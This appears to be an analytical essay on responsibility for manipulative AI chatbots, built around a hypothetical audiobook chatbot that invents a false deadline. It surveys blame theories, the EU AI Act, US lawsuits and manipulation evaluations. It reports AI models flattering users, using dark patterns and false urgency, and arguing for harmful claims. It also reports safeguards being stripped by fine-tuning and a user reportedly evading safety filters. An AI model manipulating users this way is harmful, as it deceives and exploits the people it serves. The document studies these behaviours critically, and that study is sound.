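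Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different measure, which applies to outcomes that either happen or don't. They hold that someone who votes for the winner of an election is more responsible for the result if the vote was 6–5 than if it was 11–0. The degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the smallest number of votes, including the voter's own, that would have to change to reverse the result. It is 1 for the 6–5 vote and one-sixth for the 11–0 vote.

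Suppose the average figures apply exactly to the woman, and she will stay only if something moves her by at least 9 points. She would then leave if any one of the three factors were removed, so each has a degree of 1, the highest possible. If 6 points were enough, she would stay without the disclosures, and their degree would be 0. Neither result resembles the Shapley values.

### Control, knowledge, benefit, concealment and repair

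Causal shares alone are not enough to determine who should have acted differently. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a framework with nine factors, including causality, role, knowledge, capability and intent. Fewer factors are enough for a persuasive chatbot.

Control is the ability to change what the chatbot tells people. The developer controls how the model tends to respond, and the deployer controls the prompt, the offer and any software that checks replies before customers see them. Both can only influence which kinds of reply are likely, because neither approves individual replies the way a politician approves a ghostwriter's speech.

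Knowledge matters because a party can prevent only what it can foresee. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given its own beliefs. If the audiobook company thought there was one chance in ten that its instruction would make the difference, its degree of blame would be 0.1. Taken literally, this definition lets a company reduce its blame by never looking into the effects of its instruction. Thompson's standard is better because it is based on what a competent company would have known.

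Benefit is weaker evidence of responsibility. The audiobook company gains a subscriber and the developer gains a fee, but a business can profit innocently from someone else's mistake. Still, a party that profits from an error has a reason not to look for it. When nobody is to blame, it also seems fairer for that party to bear the loss than for the customer to bear it.

Concealment deprives other parties of knowledge and control. For example, a customer cannot allow for an aim that the deployer hides from her, and a deployer cannot guard against a fault that the developer knows about but doesn't mention. In both cases, the party that concealed the information bears the blame that might otherwise have fallen on the uninformed party.

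Those who can help repair the harm have a duty to do so, even if they were not at fault. Only the developer can change how the model behaves, while the audiobook company can return the money and write to everyone else who accepted the same offer.

Blame depends on control and knowledge, and concealment can shift it from one party to another. Benefit mostly affects who should pay, and the power to repair mostly affects who has to act next.

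### Three variations on the case

Suppose the audiobook company had honestly told the chatbot to explain the terms and help the customer decide, but the developer had trained the model so heavily on users' approval and sales talk that it invented a deadline anyway. Without the instruction to keep customers, the hypothetical figures give a total effect of 2 points, of which the tuning's Shapley value is 1.5. The developer's causal contribution is less than half what it was in the original case, yet it now deserves nearly all the blame, because it controlled the model's habit of inventing deadlines and could have found it by testing.

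The audiobook company still owes the woman a refund, since it has her money and the false offer went out in its name. If it took reasonable care in choosing and checking the chatbot, it is not to blame for the first false deadline. But if it leaves the chatbot running after learning of the problem from a complaint, it will be to blame for what happens to the next customer.

In another version, the woman writes that she loves books but never makes time for them, and asks the chatbot to talk her into staying. Her request may well be the largest cause of her decision. If the chatbot persuades her with true points about the credits and the novels, nobody is to blame and nothing needs repair. But her request doesn't cover the false deadline, just as someone who asks a friend to talk her into going for a run doesn't expect the friend to lie that the park is closing for good tomorrow.

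Asking for persuasion can create duties towards other people. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that every prompt carries its writer's values and intentions into the output. They think a user deceives people if she gets a model to confirm what she already believes and then presents the reply as objective analysis. If the woman forwarded the chatbot's case for the subscription to her husband as an independent review, she would be to blame for misleading him, whatever the companies had done.

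Suppose the audiobook company runs a website that looks like an independent guide to audiobook services. The chatbot there states only true facts, but it has instructions to steer people towards this company. If the same factors had the same effects as on a website that carried the company's name, the causal shares would be identical, but the blame would be different. The woman would have treated a seller's advice with some caution, and the company prevented her from doing so. It is to blame even if she enjoys the novels. Since there is no false statement to correct, repairing the wrong means telling her who was advising her and letting her cancel without a penalty. The developer shares the blame if it knew, or should have known, what the website was for.

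### Whom users blame

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who was responsible for manipulative replies. They wrote 11 scenarios based on real incidents, each with two replies to the same message. One reply contained a "dark pattern", a web design term for a feature that misleads or pressures people. The researchers did not tell participants which one.

When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. When a chatbot cited academic references it had probably made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six blamed the user in a scenario about excessive flattery, and one of them explained that people "just blindly trust" the model.

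Earlier studies of misleading web pages found that users overwhelmingly blamed the business. Shi and colleagues think that participants who noticed manipulation tended to attribute it to deliberate design, and that participants were more willing to blame the model or the user when the behaviour seemed normal. Disclaimers further complicated blame; one participant held both the model and the company responsible, but thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". Users could therefore easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for behaviour they had little control over.

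The sample was small and mostly young, and participants judged written examples, not their own experiences. The researchers also counted the company and the developers as one party, so the answers don't show how people would divide blame between a business and the supplier of its model.

Shi and colleagues argue that human organisations should be accountable whatever users think. But users' opinions have practical consequences. Elish warns that people who blame themselves for an accident may not use their legal rights. Similarly, a woman who blames herself for believing the deadline is unlikely to ask for her £36 back.

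### Whether the strongest party escapes

A critic could say that dividing responsibility at all helps the strongest party, which has the resources to argue that everyone else contributed. Thompson sees the same danger. He quotes a political scientist's conclusion that everybody contributes to the inefficiency of bureaucracies, and remarks that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it.

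The objection is strongest if responsibility is a fixed amount, so that giving one party more leaves less for the others. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, rejects this idea. If two assassins shoot the same victim and either bullet would have killed him, both are fully responsible for his death, just as the two piano thieves are each to blame for the whole theft.

Kiener admits that the case is harder when both bullets were needed to kill the victim. This version is closer to a badly tuned model given a careless instruction. If causing a death means supplying the energy for it, each assassin did less than one whose bullet could have killed alone, but if it means making a difference, each did more, because the victim would have lived if either had not fired. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but on either one both assassins are responsible for the whole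 death, because nobody can cause part of a death.

Money is different because the woman should get her £36 back only once, so the companies have a reason to argue over how to split the refund. She should not have to wait while they argue. The audiobook company took her money, so it should repay her first and then recover from the developer whatever share it can justify.

The duty to prevent the next false deadline can also end up belonging to none of the companies. Thompson proposes giving such duties to particular people. After a failure, investigators should separate the faults in an organisation's structure from the mistakes of individuals. The organisation should then appoint overseers to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the harm happens again. Overseers need independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because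 the people who know most about an organisation usually have friends in it.

Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge any individual. The commission said it aimed to give the fullest possible account and identify lessons, but Thompson considers that a reason to name people. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise found that teams of AI agents did better when one agent was the safety lead.

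Each company in the audiobook case would need an overseer. The developer's overseer would test how the model behaves when instructed to sell, while the audiobook company's would read samples of conversations and have the authority to switch the chatbot off. A developer with hundreds of clients might prefer a contract that gives the whole duty to the clients. But the audiobook company cannot retrain the model, so such a contract would give it a duty it could not fully carry out. If duties instead depended on the ability to fix problems, the most capable party would have the most duties.

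## How the law places responsibility now

A contract between the two companies can settle which of them pays in the end, but it does not cancel either company's legal duties. The law that best fits the false deadline is the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which forbids a business to state falsely that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. Britain has an equivalent rule. The directive applies to the trader, here the audiobook company, whoever or whatever wrote the sentence. It also bans misleading customers in general, without requiring proof of intent, so the company could still be in breach even if it never meant to hurry anyone.

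Few of the harms people fear from chatbots fit neatly under an existing rule. The EU has written a new rule, while American plaintiffs are mostly suing under laws on defective products and false advertising. Each approach depends on a view of who did the persuading, though lawyers seldom describe it in those terms.

### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI. The list has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and the ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), remains in force as of December 2026. The European Commission published guidelines on the list in February 2025. In *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Arthur Cox explains that the guidelines break each ban into conditions, and that a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them. The main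 conditions for Article 5(1)(a) are a technique, a distortion of behaviour and a significant harm.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines treat subliminal techniques as covert ones that work below conscious awareness, although the ban also applies when people know about a technique but cannot resist it. A chatbot's user reads every word, so the manipulative and deceptive categories matter more here, and the false deadline is plainly deceptive.

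The technique must also materially distort behaviour, which means it must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. If the woman would have stayed for the credits anyway, the deadline does not meet this condition, but neither she nor a regulator could easily find out whether she would have.

Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group. Spending £36 on audiobooks would hardly qualify, but taking out a ruinous loan because a chatbot used the same deadline to hurry the borrower might.

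The Act's most important wording for identifying the persuader is "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Because an effect is enough, a regulator need not show that anyone wanted to distort a decision. The Commission also reads "purposefully", the Act's description of the technique, fairly loosely, although the word seems to require intention. It recognises in its guidelines that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training text or from feedback without its makers wanting this. That reading is close to Klenk's definition of manipulation, which doesn't require intention, and it would rule out the audiobook company's best excuse.

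The guidelines are not binding. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over how the law is interpreted, and that the Commission wants regulators to judge case by case. A court could still give "purposefully" its ordinary meaning.

A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the same tests of distortion and significant harm for both bans. Under Article 5(1)(b), a user's vulnerability rightly counts against the company.

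### Providers and deployers

The Act prohibits placing a manipulative system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. A "provider", roughly the developer, does the first two, and a deployer does the third. A business that builds a chatbot on a rented model and launches it under its own name may count as the chatbot's provider, even if it doesn't see itself as one, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model.

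In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against manipulation they can reasonably foresee, and to exclude prohibited uses in their terms. Deployers must not use a system manipulatively or bypass its safeguards. The Commission thus treats the companies as the speakers and divides responsibility between them according to what each can control.

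Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act does not apply to research, development or testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in the real world. A developer can therefore reward a model for pleasing people during training, as OpenAI did, without violating the ban until it releases the model.

Companies that violate Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine goes to the state, so a person who has lost money must seek compensation under another law.

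### Manipulation as a systemic risk

A separate part of the Act does cover what developers of the largest models do before release. It requires them to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect the whole EU market or society. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It lists four such risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

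A developer that signs the code has to estimate how much its model adds to each risk, usually by testing it, and decide whether the result is acceptable before putting the model on the market. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

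Article 5 concerns a technique that harms somebody, while the code concerns what a model is capable of doing to a population. Under the code, the developer is responsible for how persuasive a model is, even when an unknown deployer will choose what it argues for. The audiobook company has no duties under the code.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI is an app in which users talk to fictional characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become addicted to it and attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

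On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

The company had argued that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims. Conway answered that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (quoted in Courthouse News). Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, stresses that the defence failed "at least for now", because the company could have raised it again with more evidence.

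As Goldman reads the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the company based its defence on users' right to receive the words and avoided saying who had spoken them. This left it free to deny being the publisher in another case, such as one over defamation. Goldman, who criticises the ruling, thinks it absurd to doubt that strings of words are speech, but accepts that Conway could fairly have asked whose speech it was.

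Garcia's main claims assumed that the persuasion came from how the company had built its app. Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for injuries it causes, often without proof of carelessness. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe the prevailing view that software is a service, not a product. Conway departed from this view in part. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her conclusion that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of possible defects included the lack of age checks. On this view, the company is liable for the rules of its software, which Bogost would call procedural rhetoric, but not for what a character says under those rules.

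The ruling also extended beyond the company that ran the app. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model and helped integrate it, and Conway let her argue that this made Google a component manufacturer. Goldman worries that any developer that rents out a model could be liable for whatever a client's chatbot does. That would help the woman with the audiobooks, who could choose which company to sue, but it might lead developers to stop renting out their models.

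One allegation was that Google employees had reportedly warned in 2021 that people would read too much into a model's text, because they take strings of words to express the intent of someone who has "accountability for what is said". The quoted words come from a paper on stochastic parrots by Bender and colleagues, which argues that models intend nothing. Conway treated the warning as support for inferring that Google knew the product was defective.

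The case never reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy of CNN, who could not obtain the terms. Conway's ruling has encouraged other plaintiffs, but other courts do not have to follow it.

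European law is about to draw a similar distinction. A revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and counts medically recognised psychological damage as an injury, but it excludes pure information.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The Raines allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become and let them continue because the company valued engagement above his safety. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their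 Chatbots* (2026) explains that the test for the design claim is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

All these claims treat the developer as the persuader. The parents need to show only that OpenAI built and sold something with a dangerous tendency, not that anyone there wanted a particular reply.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer of November 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" (IBTimes UK, *Adam Raine*) and relied on its user agreement. It further claimed that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get round the safety filters (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects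 ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*).

This defence makes the user the main cause of what he read. According to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of a news report, the filing also mentioned the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". By adding other people as causes, the defence starts to resemble a network account, and it has the same weakness of showing that several parties contributed without showing that OpenAI's contribution was blameless.

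The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was accusing Adam of using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The dispute over misuse depends on what OpenAI could foresee. A company can't foresee every trick for evading a filter, but it can easily foresee that a distressed teenager might confide in a chatbot. The hundred referrals to help can support either side, since they suggest both that the model responded appropriately and that the system detected the danger each time.

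If the case reaches a jury and the parents win, the jurors may have to divide the fault by percentage. California's rule of comparative fault lets them assign a share to the injured person, in this case a 16-year-old boy, and reduce the damages accordingly. They would be making a moral judgement that a Shapley value leaves out.

Lawler reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* that OpenAI also invoked a separate defence, Section 230, a 1996 law under which an online service is not liable as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This defence works only if somebody else provided the words in the chat. In Latour's terms, the model would have to be a mere intermediary, but it evidently composes its replies.

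The case has no reported ruling on the merits. In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI, including this one, be coordinated, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion concern deaths, and that three of the five people who died were adults, so a defence based on age limits will not help OpenAI in those three cases.

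### The state attorneys general

State governments have instead targeted what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a statement from OpenAI's web page for parents, followed by "Not so." PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

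Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main allegation as false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite the imitation of human emotion, and flattery by some models, as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent.

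These suits involve two acts of persuasion. In the first, OpenAI persuades parents that its product is safe. OpenAI is the speaker in the ordinary sense, since its employees wrote and approved the words. In the second, the product persuades its users, and the states attribute this to OpenAI too, because of the choices it made in training. The first is much easier to prove, because a state can compare a safety claim with what the company knew and does not have to show that a conversation with a model led to anyone's decision.

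The manipulation allegation is harder to prove because it attributes a purpose to OpenAI, which describes GPT-4o's flattery as a mistake. Consumer law often lets a state win without proving intent, so the states may not need to show that the flattery was deliberate.

OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, Bernard and Hendrix report. In this answer, OpenAI accepts that it has a duty to protect young users and disputes only whether it has failed to meet that duty.

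OpenAI has argued more aggressively in private suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose perpetrator had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, also from Law360, reports its arguments that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. This defense treats the reply as neutral information and the user as the only person who acted on it, which is plausible for facts anyone could look up but much less plausible for encouragement.

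Florida has also opened a criminal investigation on a theory that comes closer than any of these lawsuits to blaming the model itself. According to The Innovation Attorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, the theory is that ChatGPT, if it were a person, could be charged as a principal, like someone who counsels another to commit a crime. No American court has applied this theory to software. Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to charge the company instead, and the relevant state of mind would then be that of people who never saw the conversation.

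None of the nine suits has reached trial. OpenAI tried to move Florida's suit to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts therefore have similar claims before them, and they may well disagree.

### The free speech objection

Critics of these lawsuits object that the First Amendment exists to protect persuasion. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out Character Technologies' argument. American courts have repeatedly dismissed claims that books, films, music or games led someone to violence or suicide, because a publisher that had to pay whenever an audience member did something terrible would publish very little. In the company's view, users also have a right to receive the words, and would lose it if a court ordered the company to change what its characters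 may say.

Conway separated defects in the app from ideas within it, but Goldman argues that nobody can describe the defects without discussing what the app tells people. A federal court in Illinois accepted a similar argument in a case about the allegedly addictive game platform Roblox. The court held that constitutional protection does not "disappear simply because expression is impactful".

Plaintiffs have offered two replies. One is that a model's output isn't speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports Garcia's side, argues that the output lacks the human intention that expression requires, and cites doubts Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett voiced in 2024 about decisions left to algorithms. The other reply is that the output may be speech, but that this doesn't settle the case. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, law professor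 Mary Anne Franks points out that some speech has no protection, and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide.

The second reply is stronger. The first would leave a government free to censor chatbots, including any that criticised it, which should worry even people who have no sympathy for OpenAI.

A developer that claims its chatbot's words as its own expression has a better claim to constitutional protection, but it also admits to being the speaker, and a speaker can be liable for fraud or defamation. The admission also weakens any defense under Section 230, which protects services that carry other people's words. The developer's lawyers may argue in the alternative that the words are its own and that they are someone else's, but a court eventually has to choose between the two positions.

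Goldman is right that the line between design and content is blurred, but there is still a line. A missing age check has nothing to do with any message. Sycophancy is a harder case because it shows up only in words. Still, a developer that rewards a model for winning users' approval has not chosen to express anything in particular. The trained model will tell one user that his business plan is brilliant and another that she is right to despair. It is hard to see which of the company's ideas a court would suppress by calling that tendency a defect.

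For the audiobook company the constitutional argument would be short. American courts give no protection to false statements that propose a sale.

### Small effects on many people

The table compares what each kind of law requires.

| Law | What someone must prove | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a distorted decision, and actual or likely significant harm | Providers and deployers | Minor losses, and compensation for anyone |
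| Product liability | A defect that caused an injury | The maker of the product and perhaps of its components | Ideas, changed opinions and most purely financial losses |
| Consumer protection | A false or unfair practice towards customers | Businesses, and sometimes their executives | Most political persuasion |
| Speech law, as a defence | That the claim would punish protected expression | Anyone the claimant sues | False advertising, fraud and other unprotected speech |

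Consumer protection law works best against harms that are small for each person. No customer would hire a lawyer over £36, but a regulator can add up a million such losses, and penalties for each violation soon exceed what a company gained from the practice. The regulator still has to learn of the practice, though, and a customer who thinks the offer really did end that night has no reason to complain.

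Current law is much harder to apply to political persuasion. Suppose a developer secretly instructed its general-purpose chatbot to argue against a public policy, as Velez and colleagues did in an experiment, and changed one vote in a hundred, which could decide a close election. No voter would have an injury that product liability law recognises, and none could prove that the chatbot changed their vote. If the company had advertised the chatbot as neutral, a state might challenge the secrecy as a deceptive practice, but it would be punishing the company for the advertisement rather than the persuasion. In Europe, Article 5 covers groups as well as individuals, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot impaired people's decisions and caused significant harm, and it is hard to classify the outcome of a vote as a harm.

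The EU code of practice fits this case better than any of the laws in the table, because it deals with large populations and doesn't require a victim. But it relies on the developer to assess its own model, and to propose both how to measure the model's power to manipulate and how much of that power is acceptable.

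## What each account would have us test

A developer that wants to measure how well its model manipulates people has to separate the model's effect from the effects of everything else in the conversation. A customer may change her mind because of the deployer's instructions, the length of the replies or her own worries. A test that varies none of these cannot show which one changed her mind, so each account of who persuades needs its own test.

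| Suspected persuader | What researchers change | What they score |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The system prompt, while the model stays the same | Users' beliefs and choices |
| Developer | The rewards in training | Which replies the rewards favour, and how the trained model behaves |
| Model | Nothing: the model gets ordinary work and no persuasive goal | How often it tries to manipulate |
| Message | Length, speed and accuracy, with the source hidden | Belief after each message |
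| User | Who takes part, and when they learn of the aim | Effects on vulnerable people, and whether users still endorse the change |
| Network | One link at a time, in the real setting | Outcomes for everyone the system was meant to reach |

### With and without the company's instructions

To test the audiobook company's contribution, researchers would give two similar groups of customers the same model. One group's chatbot would have the company's system prompt, and the other's an instruction only to help the customer decide. Any difference between the groups' decisions would come from the prompt. Sabour and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind, comparing a neutral assistant with one that had a hidden objective.

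*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, and rated their view from 0 to 100. One group then chatted with a model that had a secret goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group's model also had a secret goal, but was given no tactics and told not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to try the supplement.

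Both versions of the model beat the cards on three of the four measures for policies and investments. The results for supplements were weaker, and the model without tactics was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already held. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model dull to talk to about health, and they note that the cards in that study were unusually effective. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a developer learns little about how a model would affect Indian patients by testing it on British voters.

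Judging a deployer would require another group, who chat with a helpful chatbot that has no secret goal. In this study, every chatbot had a secret goal, so the comparison with the cards combines the effect of the goal with the effect of having a conversation.

### Auditing the rewards

The developer's contribution is harder to test because it happens in training, before the model talks to any customer. An auditor could write pairs of replies that differ in one sentence, such as a false deadline or a compliment, and score both with the system that grades replies in training. If the version with the deadline regularly scored higher, the developer would be teaching its model to invent deadlines, whatever its written rules said. The auditor could then train two copies of a small model, one with the suspect reward and one without, and compare how they treat customers.

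Williams and colleagues did something close to this when they compared a model before and after training it on approval. But they designed the reward themselves, and their users were simulated. A real audit would need the developer's actual rewards and their weights, which outsiders normally can't see. The GPT-4o flattery episode showed that an audit would also have to test the rewards in combination.

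### Manipulation nobody asked for

If the model is a persuader in its own right, it should sometimes manipulate people when nobody has told it to. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for this with 660 prompts and 14 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. It tested for six "dark patterns", including flattery, favouring the developer's own products, posing as a friend to keep the user talking, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rewording it. Three of the 14 models also judged all the replies.

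On average, the models showed the pattern being tested in 48% of replies. The rate was 79% for sneaking but 13% for sycophancy, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to draw the behaviour out, so these figures do not describe ordinary conversation. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful content, isn't manipulation of the user. The test also leaves out the deployer, because Kran and colleagues could not systematically test commercial chatbots with their private system prompts. They expect models that sell subscriptions to show other patterns, such as shaming people who decline.

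The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) measures only whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, from harmless opinions to the merits of torture. The user began by rejecting each claim, and each conversation lasted three rounds. Another model then judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and it agreed with human judges 84% of the time.

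All the models argued for the harmless claims. GPT-4o tried to argue for the plainly harmful ones in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30%, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused. Kowal and colleagues also trained GPT-4o further to remove its safeguards. Its attempts to argue for mass murder then rose from 48% to 93%, a rough measure of how much the developer's training had been preventing.

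APE measures obedience, since every model was told to persuade. The audiobook company's chatbot, by contrast, added a deadline that nobody had requested. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to this case by counting eight manipulative tactics in their conversations about policy, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a secret goal, though somebody had supplied that goal too.

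A test of unrequested manipulation would give the model thousands of routine jobs, such as explaining a bill or cancelling an order, and count the manipulative tactics it uses. It would need thousands because if a model invents a deadline once in a thousand replies, a tester has to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing an invented deadline. The simulated customers would also have to vary, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained misbehaved only with the 2% of users who would welcome it.

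The number of manipulation attempts doesn't show how many succeed. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, manipulative replies were more than three times as common when the model was instructed to manipulate, but the instruction often made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mostly with people who were already resisting. Still, a developer that trained its model to avoid fear and guilt could greatly reduce the number of attempts and leave the model's influence almost unchanged.

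Akbulut and colleagues count even a failed attempt to manipulate someone as a harm, because it tries to bypass the person's reasoning. That seems right, since a salesman who lies to ten customers has wronged all ten, even if nine see through the lie.

### The message with its source hidden

To test the message, researchers would show people text without revealing who or what wrote it, and vary one property at a time. The nearest existing test is by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which an AI lost its lead over champion debaters when it had to write short replies slowly. But they changed length and speed together and did not set out to vary accuracy. A fuller version would have eight groups, one for each combination of long or short, fast or slow, and accurate or partly false replies. It could show whether a false claim persuades as well as a true one of the same length.

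Hiding the source matters because people respond to the source itself. Cheng and colleagues asked participants with medical training why an AI's analysis had changed their answers. Of the explanations the researchers classified, 58.9% fitted authority bias, meaning that the participant deferred to the AI as an expert. If participants are told the source, researchers cannot attribute such changes to the wording.

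Most experiments also measure belief only at the start and end, so they cannot show which message had the effect. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose ratings they compared, 44 had beliefs that hardly changed. The other 40 shifted substantially early on, then gradually moved partway back.

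Moore and colleagues also scored each message for Aristotle's three means of persuasion. Messages that relied more on authority were associated with smaller changes of belief, both among only 32 people and in 750 debates from an earlier study. This seems to conflict with the finding about authority bias, but people may defer to an AI that seems expert and still dislike one that keeps citing experts.

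### Users who learn of the aim

To test the user's part, researchers would give the same chatbot to people who vary in how easily they could be exploited, including some who are recently bereaved or deep in debt. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the AI's lead over human persuaders varied with 14 characteristics of the participants. Only initial attitudes and knowledge of the issue made a clear difference. The lead was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. This is mildly reassuring, but a group could be highly susceptible to both humans and AI without affecting the AI's lead, and the experiment was not designed for people in crisis. Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable groups to future research.

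Researchers could also ask whether people stand by a change of mind once they know who wanted it. Suppose the woman with the audiobooks learns that the company told its chatbot to keep her subscribed and that the half-price offer never ends. If she still wants the subscription, the credits and the novels were probably reason enough to stay, but if she cancels, her decision to stay depended on not knowing what the company had hidden.

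Akbulut and colleagues explained the deception to every participant with a video and a compulsory quiz, but only after taking all their measurements. One more rating after the quiz would have shown how much of each change survived the explanation.

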